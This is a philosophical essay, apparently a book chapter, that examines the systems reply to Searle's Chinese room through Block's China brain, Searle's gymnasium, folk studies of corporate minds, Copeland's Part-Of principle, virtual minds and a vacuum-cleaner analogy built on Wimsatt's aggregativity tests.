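Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, used a much larger crowd against functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. He began with a body that looks human from the outside but has little men in its head. A bank of lights shows them what the senses are picking up, and a card on the wall shows the current state of the system. Each man has one small task. One of them, for instance, waits until the card reads "G" and a particular light comes on, then presses a particular button and changes the card to "M". If the tasks together copy the organisation of your mind, the body behaves as you would.

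Block then replaced the little men with the roughly one billion people of China. Two-way radios link them to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the state card where everyone can see it. The whole country does this for an hour. If functionalism is true, the nation and its body have your mental states for that hour. Block thought this very doubtful, especially for qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way pain hurts.

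Block asks readers to judge the nation as a whole directly, and then explains how much weight to give that judgment. He never argues that the nation feels nothing because no citizen feels its pain. His rule is that we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, can't explain the absurdity away, and have no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. So he treats the nation of China as a challenge that functionalists have to meet, and he admits that a good enough explanation of the absurdity would defeat his argument.

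He also raised the obvious difficulty. No physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of experience, and "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" looks no better than a crowd of little men. He answers that we can ignore our doubts about brains because we know we have both brains and experiences, but we have no such knowledge about crowds. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it only supports uncertainty about the crowd and doesn't show that the crowd feels nothing.

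Block's other reason is that the designers built the system to imitate us. He says the best explanation of its screams is that someone designed it to scream as we do, so we needn't suppose that it is in pain. The same would apply to the answers from the Chinese room. But an imitation can also be the real thing. A copy of a watch tells the time if it includes the works, even if its builder only meant to imitate the original. Block's nation copies our internal organisation as well as our screams, and functionalists think the organisation is what matters.

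### A gymnasium with tokens

Searle introduced his own example of a crowd in 1990, when he was arguing with Paul and Patricia Churchland about connectionist networks. These networks are made of simple units that affect one another through connections of different strengths, or weights. The parameters of today's language models are mostly weights of this kind. In a small example from Copeland, a unit has three incoming connections with weights of 1, 2 and 3. When all three connected units are on, its total input is 6. If the weight of 2 were −2, the total would be 2. The unit switches on if the total reaches its threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the network as a whole gives the right outputs.

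The Churchlands thought that a network of this sort, working in parallel as a brain does, might escape the Chinese room argument. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of people who speak only English and do the work of the units and connections. In Copeland's more detailed version, the players pass each other green tokens for connections that excite a unit and red ones for connections that inhibit it, and the number of tokens represents the connection's weight. Each player has a list of who gets tokens and how many, and during training a coach shouts changes to the lists.

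Searle concluded that nobody in the gym understands Chinese and that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found this utterly obvious, both of the individuals and of the company collectively, because everyone there only handles meaningless symbols. His claim about the collective therefore rests on the premise about syntax, as his claim about the room did. Without that premise, his only argument is that the players don't understand Chinese.

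Copeland finds two bad inferences in the gym argument. The first is from the players' lack of understanding to the gym's, and he thinks the fallacy is even more glaring here than in the room because each player does so little of the work. The second is from the gym's lack of understanding to that of the network it simulates. Searle himself had often warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, pointing out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anyone wet. By the same reasoning, we can't conclude that real storms are dry because a simulated one is, or that the network understands nothing because the gym understands nothing.

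This second objection doesn't apply to the original room, because the operator and his rulebook together are a symbol-handling machine, not a simulation of one. A defender of Searle could also say that the gym copies the network's computation exactly, and Copeland agrees that an exact copy of a computation is that computation. But he denies that a gym could produce such a copy. A network able to converse in Chinese might have as many as a thousand million million connections, he says, which would give each of the 8 billion people on Earth about 125,000 to handle. If someone stipulates that the players can do this anyway, Copeland has no firm intuitions about a world so unlike ours.

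That seems fair as a point about intuition, although Searle can imagine a very large gym without contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland appears to endorse the systems reply when he discusses the gym. In the passage it quotes, he claims only that the players' ignorance doesn't entail the ignorance of the whole, which is the same cautious claim he made about Bill and the pyjamas.

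### Is an understanding crowd too implausible?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who rejects the idea that computation can account for consciousness, argued in 2002 against attributing understanding to a crowd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expanded Searle's room to the size of India, with the people of India doing the processing. He found it very implausible that "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" could accompany the running of the program without affecting the consciousness of the people carrying it out.

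The word "disembodied" suits his actual target, the idea that a running program creates a new mind distinct from both the operator and the physical system. The systems reply instead attributes understanding to a large physical system that contains hundreds of millions of human bodies, so the word doesn't apply to it. We also shouldn't expect the participants to notice anything, just as Dneprov's students didn't notice that they were translating from Portuguese.

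That leaves the judgment that a crowd isn't the sort of thing that understands. Block relied on a similar judgment in 1978, but two years later he was one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle. In that comment, which Philosophie.ch lists under the title *What Intuitions about Homunculi Do Not Show*, he said that we should sometimes give up our intuitions about what can think. This didn't contradict his earlier argument, because he meant the nation of China to put the burden of proof on functionalists, and his doubts were mainly about felt experience. Searle was talking about understanding and claimed to have refuted strong AI, and an intuition may be far too weak to support a refutation even if it is strong enough to show that the other side owes an explanation.

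### What people say about companies

Philosophers have usually consulted their own intuitions about groups, but Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked other people. In a 2008 study, they gave participants ten sentences about an imaginary business, Acme Corporation, and asked them to rate each one from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed thoughts, wants or intentions to the company, and five attributed feelings or experiences. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated this with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They gave another 22 students a list of ordinary actions, some typical of companies and some of individuals. Each figure in the table is the average rating for five sentences.

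| What the sentences attribute to Acme | Example | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, wants and intentions | It intends to release a new product. | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Feelings and experiences | It is experiencing great joy. | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Actions typical of companies | It is suing a competitor. | not tested | 6.5 |
| Actions typical of individuals | It is eating a burrito. | not tested | 1.5 |

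In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Knobe concluded that people apply some psychological concepts to companies but don't think companies have conscious experiences. Sytsma and Machery offer a simpler explanation. People associate joy with smiling and laughing, and a company can do neither, so the sentence about joy may sound odd for much the same reason as the one about the burrito. If so, the ratings are weak evidence about a crowd like Block's, which controls a body that can smile and wince.

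A further experiment by Knobe and Prinz seemed to isolate the role of feeling. Participants gave 5.3 to "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" but only 1.9 to "Acme Corp. is feeling upset". Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence says what the company is upset about. When they moved those words to the other sentence, "is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" scored higher (3.9) than "is upset" (3.0), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. In another test, 48 people read a stockbroker's explanation of depression as a cut in activity that gives a company time to reflect on its mistakes. They rated "Acme Corporation is depressed" at 4.1 and "is feeling depressed" at 4.0. The broad gap between thoughts and feelings appeared again on replication, but these results did not support the idea that the word "feeling" causes it.

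Knobe and Prinz also described a chair that a sorceress had endowed with a mind. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme, so they evidently don't think feelings require a biological body. Knobe and Prinz took the result to suggest that people object specifically to feelings in things made up of other agents. Sytsma and Machery point out that the chair also thinks, complains and makes requests as an individual would, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

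The reaction also varies between cultures. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that people in Hong Kong were also less willing to attribute feelings to groups, but distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did. Their 2010 paper, *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, excerpted by the blogger Soyo_Kim (2025), cites earlier work in which East Asian participants were far more willing than Western ones to treat groups as agents. Huebner and his co-authors suggest that many philosophers may be confident that groups have no minds partly because of where they live. They add that a habit of attributing minds to groups wouldn't prove that groups have them. A habit of refusing to do so wouldn't prove that groups lack minds either.

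None of the ten sentences used the word "understands". The closest was that Acme "knows" it can never compete with a rival, which averaged 6.1 in the original study and 5.6 in the replication. People thus find it quite natural to say that a company knows something, which would count against Searle if ordinary reactions were good evidence about groups. However, Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people generally take such sentences to be about the members, so that "Acme knows" means roughly that various people at Acme know. On that reading, the ratings are no evidence about whether a whole could know what none of its members knows, and a sentence saying that the gym understands Chinese would be false.

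So the experiments neither supply Searle's missing premise nor show that groups have minds. But they make it harder to claim that any unprejudiced person can see that an understanding crowd is absurd, since people's answers depend on the wording of the sentence, what the group can do and where the respondents grew up. People are more consistently reluctant to attribute feelings to companies. That reluctance would help Searle more if he could show that understanding requires feeling and that no crowd can have conscious experience.

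## A person who has memorised the whole system

In his one explicit argument about wholes and parts, Searle imagines that the operator memorises the whole system, so critics can no longer appeal to a rulebook or paper outside him. Since the operator still doesn't understand Chinese and nothing in the system is outside him, Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand it either. This conclusion needs a further premise, because something inside a person may be able to do what the person can't.

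### The Part-Of principle

The missing premise is that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it either. Copeland calls this the Part-Of principle and points out that Searle never explains why he believes it.

Taken literally, the principle is false for trivial reasons. A kidney can fit in a small box or survive its owner's death, and its owner can do neither. But the principle works well for some abilities, such as digestion. If one of a person's organs can digest milk sugar, the person can too. Someone who can't digest it therefore has no organ that can.

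Searle told Dennett that denying that his brain understands English was as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. So he accepted that a part of a person can understand a language. He therefore can't share the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that understanding belongs to people and that crediting it to a brain is a category mistake, which would have given him an easy way to dismiss the Chinese subsystem. The comparison with digestion may also explain why the Part-Of principle looked obvious to him. If he understands whatever his brain understands, then his brain can't understand anything that he doesn't.

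But an organ's abilities belong to the person only when the organ works for the person. A stomach digests for its owner because nutrients from the food enter his blood. Suppose surgeons gave a man a second stomach that took in food through one tube and emptied itself through another. It could digest pizza, and he would still go hungry. Copeland's counterexample is a mental version of this case.

### Theorems in a captive's head

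Copeland imagines that AI researchers kidnap a man and wire his skull to a keyboard and a screen. They imprint a program on a small patch of his cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has so much spare capacity that he loses none of his own abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the study of reasoning about the past and the future. (One such theorem is that whatever is happening now will always have happened.) When the researchers type in formulas, the patch produces proofs, which the man sees on the screen but doesn't understand. A part of him can therefore prove theorems of tense logic even though he can't.

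Searle could reply that the captive can now prove the theorems, since a part of him can. Copeland thinks this reply would undermine Searle's own argument. The captive says that he can't do the proofs. If we can dismiss what he says, we can also dismiss the operator's statement that he doesn't understand Chinese, but Searle's argument assumes that we should believe the operator. Copeland calls this assumption Searle's Incorrigibility Thesis and complains that Searle never defends it either.

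Searle may have an answer to the captive case. People are often wrong about what they can do, and someone might prove a theorem without knowing it. It is much harder to see how someone could understand a sentence and have no idea what it meant. So the captive's denial could be mistaken even though the operator's is reliable. The captive would then no longer be a counterexample to the principle, though the kidney still would be. But this gives no reason to think that the operator's report covers everything inside him.

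The more natural response is to limit the principle to understanding, so that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of that person does. The captive is not a counterexample to this version, because a program can prove theorems without understanding them. Copeland answers with a stranger operation, in which the researchers leave the captive's liver in place but make it emulate a brain and give it its own connections to the outside world. He thinks the principle would then fail for every form of cognition, including understanding.

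Searle's answer would depend on what "emulate" means. If the liver only runs a program, he would deny that it understands anything, and Copeland would be assuming what he needs to show. But Searle held that a machine with causal powers equivalent to a brain's could think. If the liver has all the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain, then on Searle's own view it could understand Chinese inside a man who doesn't. The version about understanding is therefore false even if Searle is right about computers.

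A defender could narrow the principle again, to say that a part of a person can't understand anything the person doesn't if that part consists entirely of the person's own rule-following. This would exclude both of Copeland's cases, in which the part works by itself while the captive lies on the couch, but still cover the operator, who carries out every step of the Chinese program deliberately. Searle used this difference when he wrote that the Chinese subsystem is simply a part of the English one, since the operator follows rules written in English. The narrower principle has no obvious counterexample, but it covers little besides the case in dispute, and nobody who thinks that running a program can produce understanding has a reason to accept it.

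Searle didn't think he needed any such principle. In a 1980 commentary on his paper, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher of the University of Sussex accused him of assuming that another mind couldn't depend on his mental processes without his knowing. He replied that he assumed no such thing and that, for all he knew, it was false. He assumed instead that nobody can understand Chinese without knowing what any Chinese words mean, and he applied this to himself and to every subsystem inside him. That is sensible, but it makes the operator's ignorance much less useful to his argument, because he needs some other reason to say that the subsystem doesn't know what the words mean.

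### What the Chinese subsystem knows

Searle's reason is that the English subsystem knows what its words refer to, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which.

This fairly describes what the operator knows about Chinese, but the dispute is over whether it also fairly describes the subsystem. Searle describes the English subsystem by what its words are about and the Chinese subsystem by the shapes it handles. A critic could do the reverse and say that the Chinese subsystem knows the man left without eating his hamburger, while in the English subsystem one pattern of brain activity merely follows another. Neither description settles the dispute without a reason to prefer it.

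In the same passage, Searle slips back into the Part-Of principle. He says that someone could run the right program and give the right answers without understanding, "and hence the set of systems" inside that person could too. With "hence", he infers a claim about the person's parts from a claim about the person, which is the step his critics questioned.

So the squiggle answer does assume its conclusion on its own. It becomes a proper argument if Searle adds the premise that syntax is never enough for meaning, because he can then say that the subsystem has only syntax. But that premise would apply equally well to the operator with his paper, so Searle would not need him to memorise anything.

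Searle's description is more convincing for a program as limited as Schank's, which had a script for restaurants but no way of recognising a hamburger. Sloman and Croucher gave an example that supports his description. If someone tells the operator in Chinese that his house is on fire, he won't run home. They concluded that understanding requires links to beliefs, motives and decisions, and thought a richer program could provide these links.

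The fire is also a problem for critics who say that the operator himself now understands Chinese. *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, a short paper from 2004, makes this claim. It accepts that the operator with the rulebook doesn't speak Chinese, because the answers stop when someone removes the program from the room. Once he has memorised the program, however, he produces the answers himself. According to the paper, nobody can then deny that he speaks Chinese, and Searle gives no independent reason to deny that he understands it. But Searle does give a reason, which is that the operator doesn't know the stories are about restaurants. He can't translate a word of what he says, and he would sit calmly at his desk while his house burned down. If that counts as speaking Chinese, speaking a language doesn't require understanding it.

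### Another mind in the same head

Most critics agree that the operator understands no Chinese, but say that somebody else might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to David Cole in 1984, and Block also argued for it in 1998. They thought that memorising the program would not turn the operator into the system. It would be more like multiple personality, with two people in one head, one who knows only English and one who knows only Chinese. The English speaker's ignorance of Chinese would then be no more surprising than your ignorance of what your neighbour is thinking.

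The virtual mind reply develops this idea by comparing minds to virtual machines in computing, which exist because another machine runs a program that behaves like them. On this view, running the right program may likewise create a mind distinct from both the operator and the whole system of operator and rules. The encyclopedia gives the example of a video game console that can run a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, although neither description fits the console itself.

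The computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested a version of the reply in 1980, as did Sloman and Croucher. Minsky thought that ordinary minds already consist of fragments that often misread one another, so he saw the operator as an extreme case of this. Maudlin took up the reply in a 1989 paper about an imaginary computer that works by moving water between buckets, and concluded that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

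Two philosophers explained why the operator's state of mind might not matter. Haugeland argued in 2002 that Searle had imagined what it would be like to implement another mind consciously, step by step. The operator would only be the implementer, so failing to understand Chinese would be irrelevant. In 1996 David Chalmers called the operator a "demon" who only keeps the causal process going, and suggested that we might regard the case as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". On his account, the organisation behind the Chinese speaker's experiences would be quite different from that behind the demon's.

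*Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992) presents an electronic debate about this question. The computer scientist Donald Perlis stressed there that the two minds would exist at different levels. The operator's brain cells produce the operator's mind, and the operator's work plays roughly the same role for the Chinese speaker's mind. Perlis compared this to a computer, where simple operations carry out a program written in a more abstract language.

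If the operator's activity can produce a virtual mind, that is a problem for Searle's conclusion even if the Part-Of principle is true. The virtual mind would not be a part of the operator in the way that his liver is, any more than a waltz is a part of the dancer. Searle would need the broader principle that nothing a person's activity produces can understand what the person doesn't.

### Asking about breakfast

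Cole supported the virtual mind reply in 1991 by pointing out that Searle tells us little about the conversation. Schank's program answered a few questions about other people in restaurants, but a program that could pass as human would also have to answer questions about itself. The questions in the table are Cole's, and the answers are invented for illustration.

| Question | The operator, asked in English | The reply in Chinese |
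|---|---|---|
| How tall are you? | 1.80 metres | 1.62 metres |
| Where do you live? | Berkeley | Chengdu |
| What did you have for breakfast? | Toast | Rice porridge |
| What is your attitude toward Mao? | He has hardly thought about it. | A long, bitter story about a grandfather |

The Chinese answers are not the operator's. Apart from his willingness to work hard, nothing about him affects them. If a short Norwegian who had skipped breakfast replaced him, the answers would still mention rice porridge, but they would change if someone edited the program's data. Zinbiel's room with two slots relies on the same difference in where the answers come from. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to someone other than the operator.

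He further argues that this someone isn't the whole system either. Suppose a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express a different set of memories and opinions and deny any knowledge of the other language. No single mind could both know Korean and not know it, so if there are minds here at all, there are two. They can't both be identical with the one system that runs them, and picking one would be arbitrary.

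Answers that seem to come from two different people don't prove that there are two extra minds. A novelist can write letters from a Chinese grandmother and a Korean soldier without creating any. Cole could answer that a novelist understands both sets of letters, whereas the operator understands neither set of answers. Schank suggested in 1980 that the understanding belongs to whoever wrote the rules. That could explain the answers the programmers planned, but they will never have seen most of the questions, and they may not share the bitterness about Mao that the answers express.

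A more serious problem for Cole is that the claim to have eaten rice porridge is false. To pass as human, a program must invent a body and a past. Its answers therefore show a consistent character, who could be either a mind with many false beliefs or a well-made fiction. In the 1992 debate, the computer scientist Patrick Hayes wondered what would happen if someone asked the memorised program, in Chinese, what was in its left trouser pocket. It might say it knew nothing about any trousers, or the operator's hand might move to check without his knowing why. If the program handles only written symbols, it can't check and can only make something up.

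Cole's test does show something more modest. When we ask the operator whether he understands Chinese, his "no" is a true answer about himself, and he has no connection with the height, home or breakfast in the answers.

### Searle's periscope

The psychologist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's paper, and he meant to write a critique of it. In the late 1980s he followed a discussion of the argument on Usenet, an early system of internet forums, and found the objections so bad that he spent his time defending Searle. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), Harnad calls the memorising version of the argument "decisive".

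His defence begins with computationalism, the theory that mental states are computational states. Computationalists hold that it doesn't matter what a computer is made of as long as it runs the right program. So if one thing understands Chinese purely because of the program it runs, everything else that runs the program must understand Chinese too. We can't usually check whether something else has a mind, because we can't become that thing. But if computationalism is true, a person who runs the program is in the same computational state as the computer, and can check for understanding from the inside. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope".

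The periscope works only if the person is everything that runs the program, which is why Harnad thinks the memorising matters so much. He accepts that the argument would not work against a machine that understands partly because of processes other than computation, since the operator could not then be the entire system. For the same reason, he thinks Searle went too far in claiming to show that computation has nothing to do with understanding, when the argument shows only that understanding can't be computation alone.

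Harnad considers the second mind an excuse invented to save the theory. In the 1992 debate he said that multiple personality normally has causes such as early sexual abuse, and that nobody develops it by memorising symbols. He concedes that a hidden Chinese speaker is logically possible and that Searle's argument is therefore not a proof, but he thinks people could save even creationism with this kind of speculation.

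Perlis replied that Searle and Harnad were begging the question. The computationalism Perlis had in mind predicts that the operator won't notice the mind he is producing, since that mind exists at a different level. When Searle calls this result implausible, he is only calling computationalism implausible, which doesn't refute it.

Perlis seems right about the periscope. The operator would report the same ignorance whether or not his work was producing another mind, so his report can't help us decide. Harnad's point about plausibility still stands, and we can fairly ask for some positive reason to believe in the second mind. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence against it, because nobody has memorised a program that could hold a conversation, let alone run one.

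Harnad also admits that the argument works only if understanding is conscious, which he says Searle never made explicit. People who can't recall a phone number sometimes find that their fingers can still dial it, and we are willing to say that they know it. A critic could say that the operator similarly understands Chinese unconsciously. Harnad answers that unconscious knowledge counts as mental only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and then only for short periods. Someone who exchanged letters with a pen pal for a lifetime without knowing what the letters meant would be more like a sleepwalker. This is a good answer to anyone who credits the operator with unconscious understanding, but it doesn't affect the virtual mind reply, on which the Chinese speaker is someone other than the operator and might be fully conscious.

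### Is the operator running the program?

Hayes thought Searle's argument failed for a different reason. A rule that enters a computer's processor causes the machine to change state, whereas the operator reads a rule and decides to obey it, and could decide not to. Hayes compared him to a programmer who works through code with pencil and paper to find a mistake. In his view neither of them is running the program, so the operator's ignorance has no bearing on computers that do run programs.

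The other participants in the debate that Hayes and colleagues published were not persuaded. Block said that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way to become a mechanism that obeys them. Perlis pointed out that people often interrupt computers, and nobody concludes that the program wasn't running beforehand. Harnad imagined an abacus with a single bead and asked what difference it could make whether a finger or a machine moved the bead.

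Their objections look sound, and Hayes's view would also be awkward for defenders of the systems reply. If the operator isn't running the program when he has memorised it, he presumably isn't running it with a rulebook and paper either. Then nothing in the room is running it, and Searle would be right that nothing there understands Chinese, though for a reason that doesn't apply to computers.

### An experiment with letters

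Nobody could memorise the rulebook, but in 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach tested a miniature version on real people. He used a finite field, a limited set of numbers with its own rules of arithmetic. The simplest finite fields work like a clock with a prime number of hours. On a five-hour clock, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so participants saw only which letters went with which. They began with the rules in a table and later worked from memory.

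The participants mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters meant, as Searle would have expected. Kaernbach then tested whether they had some understanding they couldn't report. He compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a control group who knew what the task was about. The patterns were quite similar, which might suggest that something in the first group was handling the letters as numbers. But Kaernbach could explain the similarity by how much people had to hold in memory and by response priming, in which one response makes a later one quicker. He found no sign of hidden knowledge of what the letters meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia records this as a negative result for the virtual mind reply.

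The experiment gives Harnad a little support, since it is evidence that people don't unconsciously pick up the meaning of symbols just by learning rules for them. But it hardly tests the virtual mind reply, whose defenders expect a second mind only from a program rich enough to hold a conversation. A small table of letters doesn't encode any opinions or memories. Reaction times also measure the participant rather than any virtual mind. If a virtual mind did exist, its knowledge would show in the content of the answers and needn't affect how quickly the participant produced them. Even a positive result would most naturally have meant that the participants had half-noticed the arithmetic themselves.

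## A car and a vacuum cleaner

Machines are a simpler test than companies or crowds because none of their parts is a person, so we don't have to ask which part knows what.

No part of a car drives. An engine running at full power on a workbench goes nowhere, and a loose wheel only rolls downhill. No part of a vacuum cleaner cleans a carpet either. If you laid the motor, hose, filter and plastic casing side by side on a dirty carpet, it would stay dirty. Properly assembled, they make a machine that cleans the carpet, and nobody finds this hard to believe. Switching it on would refute anyone who argued that it can't clean carpets because its parts can't.

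Searle's remark about the person and the bits of paper sounds a lot like the visitor's. *Responding to Searle*, a textbook discussion of the Chinese room, expresses doubt that he has much sound argument, "rather than rhetoric", against the systems reply. Its objection is that he lists the physical things in the room but leaves out how they work together. A list of what a human being contains would mention carbon, oxygen and "a few other odds and ends", and nobody would guess from it that people understand anything. The discussion adds that this objection doesn't make the systems reply correct.

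### From the motor to the dust

The motor of a vacuum cleaner spins a fan, which blows air out through the exhaust. This lowers the pressure inside the machine, so the higher pressure in the room pushes air in through the cleaning head. Best Cordless Vacuum Guide's *How I Test Vacuum Suction (Water Lift Method & Real Results)* compares this to drinking through a straw. The incoming air pulls dust off the carpet and carries it to a filter, which traps the dust and lets the air through.

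ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measuring Air Performance Characteristics of Vacuum Cleaners* (2021), an industry standard, defines suction as the difference between the pressure of the surrounding air and the lower pressure that the machine produces. Airflow is the volume of air that moves in a given time. Multiplying the two gives the air power, the rate at which the moving air does work. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine produces a pressure difference of 12 kilopascals, about an eighth of atmospheric pressure, and moves 0.015 cubic metres (15 litres) of air a second:

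12,000 pascals × 0.015 cubic metres per second = 180 watts

If you take out the fan, there is no pressure difference, so the air power is zero. If you leave the hose off its seal, the fan pulls in air through the gap instead, and the air power at the cleaning head falls to almost nothing. Every part still works in both cases. Testers following ASTM's procedure therefore have to seal the joint between the hose and the test chamber.

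During the test, an engineer lets air into the chamber through smaller and smaller holes, then closes the opening completely. The table shows the results for an imaginary machine whose suction falls steadily as its airflow increases.

| Opening | Suction | Airflow | Air power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 kPa | 0 litres per second | 0 W |
| Small | 18 kPa | 7.5 litres per second | 135 W |
| Medium | 12 kPa | 15 litres per second | 180 W |
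| Large | 6 kPa | 22.5 litres per second | 135 W |
| Unrestricted | 0 kPa | 30 litres per second | 0 W |

Suction is strongest when the opening is completely blocked, but then no air moves and the machine can't pick anything up. The same parts in the same places can therefore produce anything from 0 to 180 watts, depending on what the cleaning head is touching.

The analogy has a weak point. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measuring Air Performance Characteristics of Vacuum Cleaner Motor/Fan* (2018) covers tests of the motor and fan by themselves, which also measure suction and air power. So one component can do what the whole machine does, at least in moving air. A defender of Searle could say that the vacuum cleaner gets its suction from a part that has suction, much as the room gets its ability to answer questions in English from an operator who speaks English.

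This is a fair objection to using suction as the example, although the motor and fan are themselves an assembly, and neither produces suction alone. It is a weaker objection to using cleaning, because a motor and fan held over a rug without a hose or filter would mostly blow the dust around. ASTM warns that its results don't show how much air power a machine has during actual cleaning, because this also depends on the tools and the surface.

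So it matters which ability we choose. Dennett made a similar point in his 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. Searle had said that his stomach digests pizza, and Dennett asked whether he would also say that his stomach eats pizza, and which part of him enjoys it. Some abilities belong to a part as well as to the whole, and others only to the whole. We can't tell which kind understanding is by comparing it with digestion, because someone else could as easily compare it with enjoyment.

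### Properties that add up

Some properties do pass from the parts to the whole in a simple way. If the motor of a vacuum cleaner weighs 2 kilograms, the hose 1 and everything else 3, the machine weighs 6 kilograms, and so does a heap of its parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, calls such properties aggregative. He is a philosopher of biology, and he gives four tests for them:

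1. Swapping parts with one another, or with equivalent parts from elsewhere, makes no difference to the property.
2. Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property.
3. Taking the whole apart and regrouping the parts makes no difference.
4. The parts don't help or hinder one another in producing the property.

Few properties pass all four tests, and mass is the only truly aggregative one among the examples Wimsatt tabulates. Two lumps of uranium may each be too small to sustain a nuclear chain reaction but sustain one together, so adding more of the same material can produce something new. Volume fails the fourth test because salt and water interact and take up less space once the salt has dissolved than they did separately. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has four subunits that take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would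 alone.

He also warns that a property can look aggregative because we have kept the arrangement fixed without noticing. His example is a row of amplifiers, each of which multiplies the strength of a signal. If they multiply it by 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, the row multiplies it by 120 in whatever order we connect them, but only because they are in a row. If we instead connect them as two separate pairs and add the outputs, the total depends on which amplifiers we pair. Pairing 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 gives 6 + 20 = 26, whereas pairing 2 with 4 and 3 with 5 gives 8 + 15 = 23.

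The next table applies the four tests to mass, suction and understanding. The example for understanding is a person who knows Chinese, since everyone agrees that such a person understands the language.

| Test | Mass of a vacuum cleaner | Suction at its cleaning head | A person's understanding of Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping parts | No change | Lost if the fan ends up outside the airtight casing | Lost if brain cells change places at random |
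| Adding or removing parts | Only the amount changes | Lost altogether without the fan | May survive the loss of a few cells, but not of the whole brain |
| Taking apart and regrouping | No change | Lost if someone saws the fan in half | Lost if someone separates the brain into small blocks |
| No interaction | Passes | Fails, because the motor has to turn the fan | Fails, because brain cells excite and inhibit one another |

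The results depend on what we count as a part. Swapping two identical screws doesn't affect the vacuum cleaner's suction, and swapping two pencils doesn't affect the Chinese room. But if we count the pages of the rulebook as parts and shuffle them, the answers turn into nonsense. So the room's ability to answer questions in Chinese is not aggregative. We can't run the tests on the room's understanding without first deciding whether the room has any.

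Wimsatt's tests show when a part-to-whole inference is safe. If a property is aggregative, meaning that it simply adds up from the parts, and no part has any of it, the whole has none either. Searle could infer that the system doesn't understand Chinese if understanding worked like mass, but a Chinese speaker's understanding fails every test. Wimsatt calls the view that a whole is nothing but its parts "nothing-but-ism", and he thinks it is justified only for aggregative properties. Searle's remark about a person and bits of paper is similar to this view.

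Failing the tests doesn't show that a particular whole has the property. Suction fails them too, and most objects have no suction. The failure only removes one reason for being sure that the system understands nothing.

### Whether understanding is like cleaning

Copeland's story about Bill and the pyjamas showed that the inference from a part to a whole is invalid by itself. The vacuum cleaner example shows this too, without relying on company law or on another part that does the cleaning. So there is no general rule that a whole lacks an ability if its parts lack it, even for an ability as plain and physical as cleaning.

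But it is unusually easy to agree on whether a machine can clean, because we define cleaning by its effect. If the dust was in the carpet and is now in the bag, the machine has cleaned the carpet, and it would be odd to ask whether it had *really* cleaned it or had only behaved as though it had. Searle does ask this kind of question about the room, namely whether it really understands Chinese or only answers as though it did.

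Engineers can also work out what the machine will do from its parts and their arrangement. Wimsatt calls this a reductive explanation. His example is an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. You can build one by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these components produces anything like this signal by itself, but engineers can use a well-understood theory to calculate the signal's frequency and strength from the properties of the parts. Wimsatt sees no mystery in this, but he counts it as emergence because the result depends on how the parts are organised.

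The Chinese answers also have a reductive explanation, since anyone with enough patience could derive each one step by step from the question and the rulebook. But Searle never doubted that the system produces the answers. To complete the analogy, his critics would also have to show that a system which produces such answers in the right way understands Chinese. Those who define understanding by what a system can do will think the derivation already explains it, while those who think understanding is something further will say the derivation explains only the answers.

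Dennett takes the first view. In his letter he argued that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and that an artificial brain able to control a body just as a natural one does would give that body a mind. He pointed out that a computer running an oil refinery really controls it rather than simulating control. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric locomotive can pull the same train at the same speed but work on quite different principles inside. Likewise, he said, a robot connected to a system of beer cans could in principle behave exactly like a human being yet have no mental states.

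The locomotive comparison shows that the same behaviour can have different causes, which is all Searle needed to show that his view isn't absurd. But both locomotives pull the train. The system's inner workings matter a great deal if understanding is like running on steam, but not if it is like pulling a train, where only the result counts. Searle thought it was more like running on steam, but he needs a reason for this beyond the comparison itself.

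Searle could say that we know how a motor and a fan produce suction but have no idea how rules and paper could produce understanding. That is true, but we have the same trouble with people. In *Searle on Mind and Brain*, the philosopher Colin McGinn objects to Searle's own account of the mind on the grounds that no amount of combining and connecting brain cells seems able to produce thoughts and sensations. Since people do have thoughts, our failure to see how a collection of parts could produce thoughts is poor evidence that it doesn't.

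### Cars, doors and thermostats

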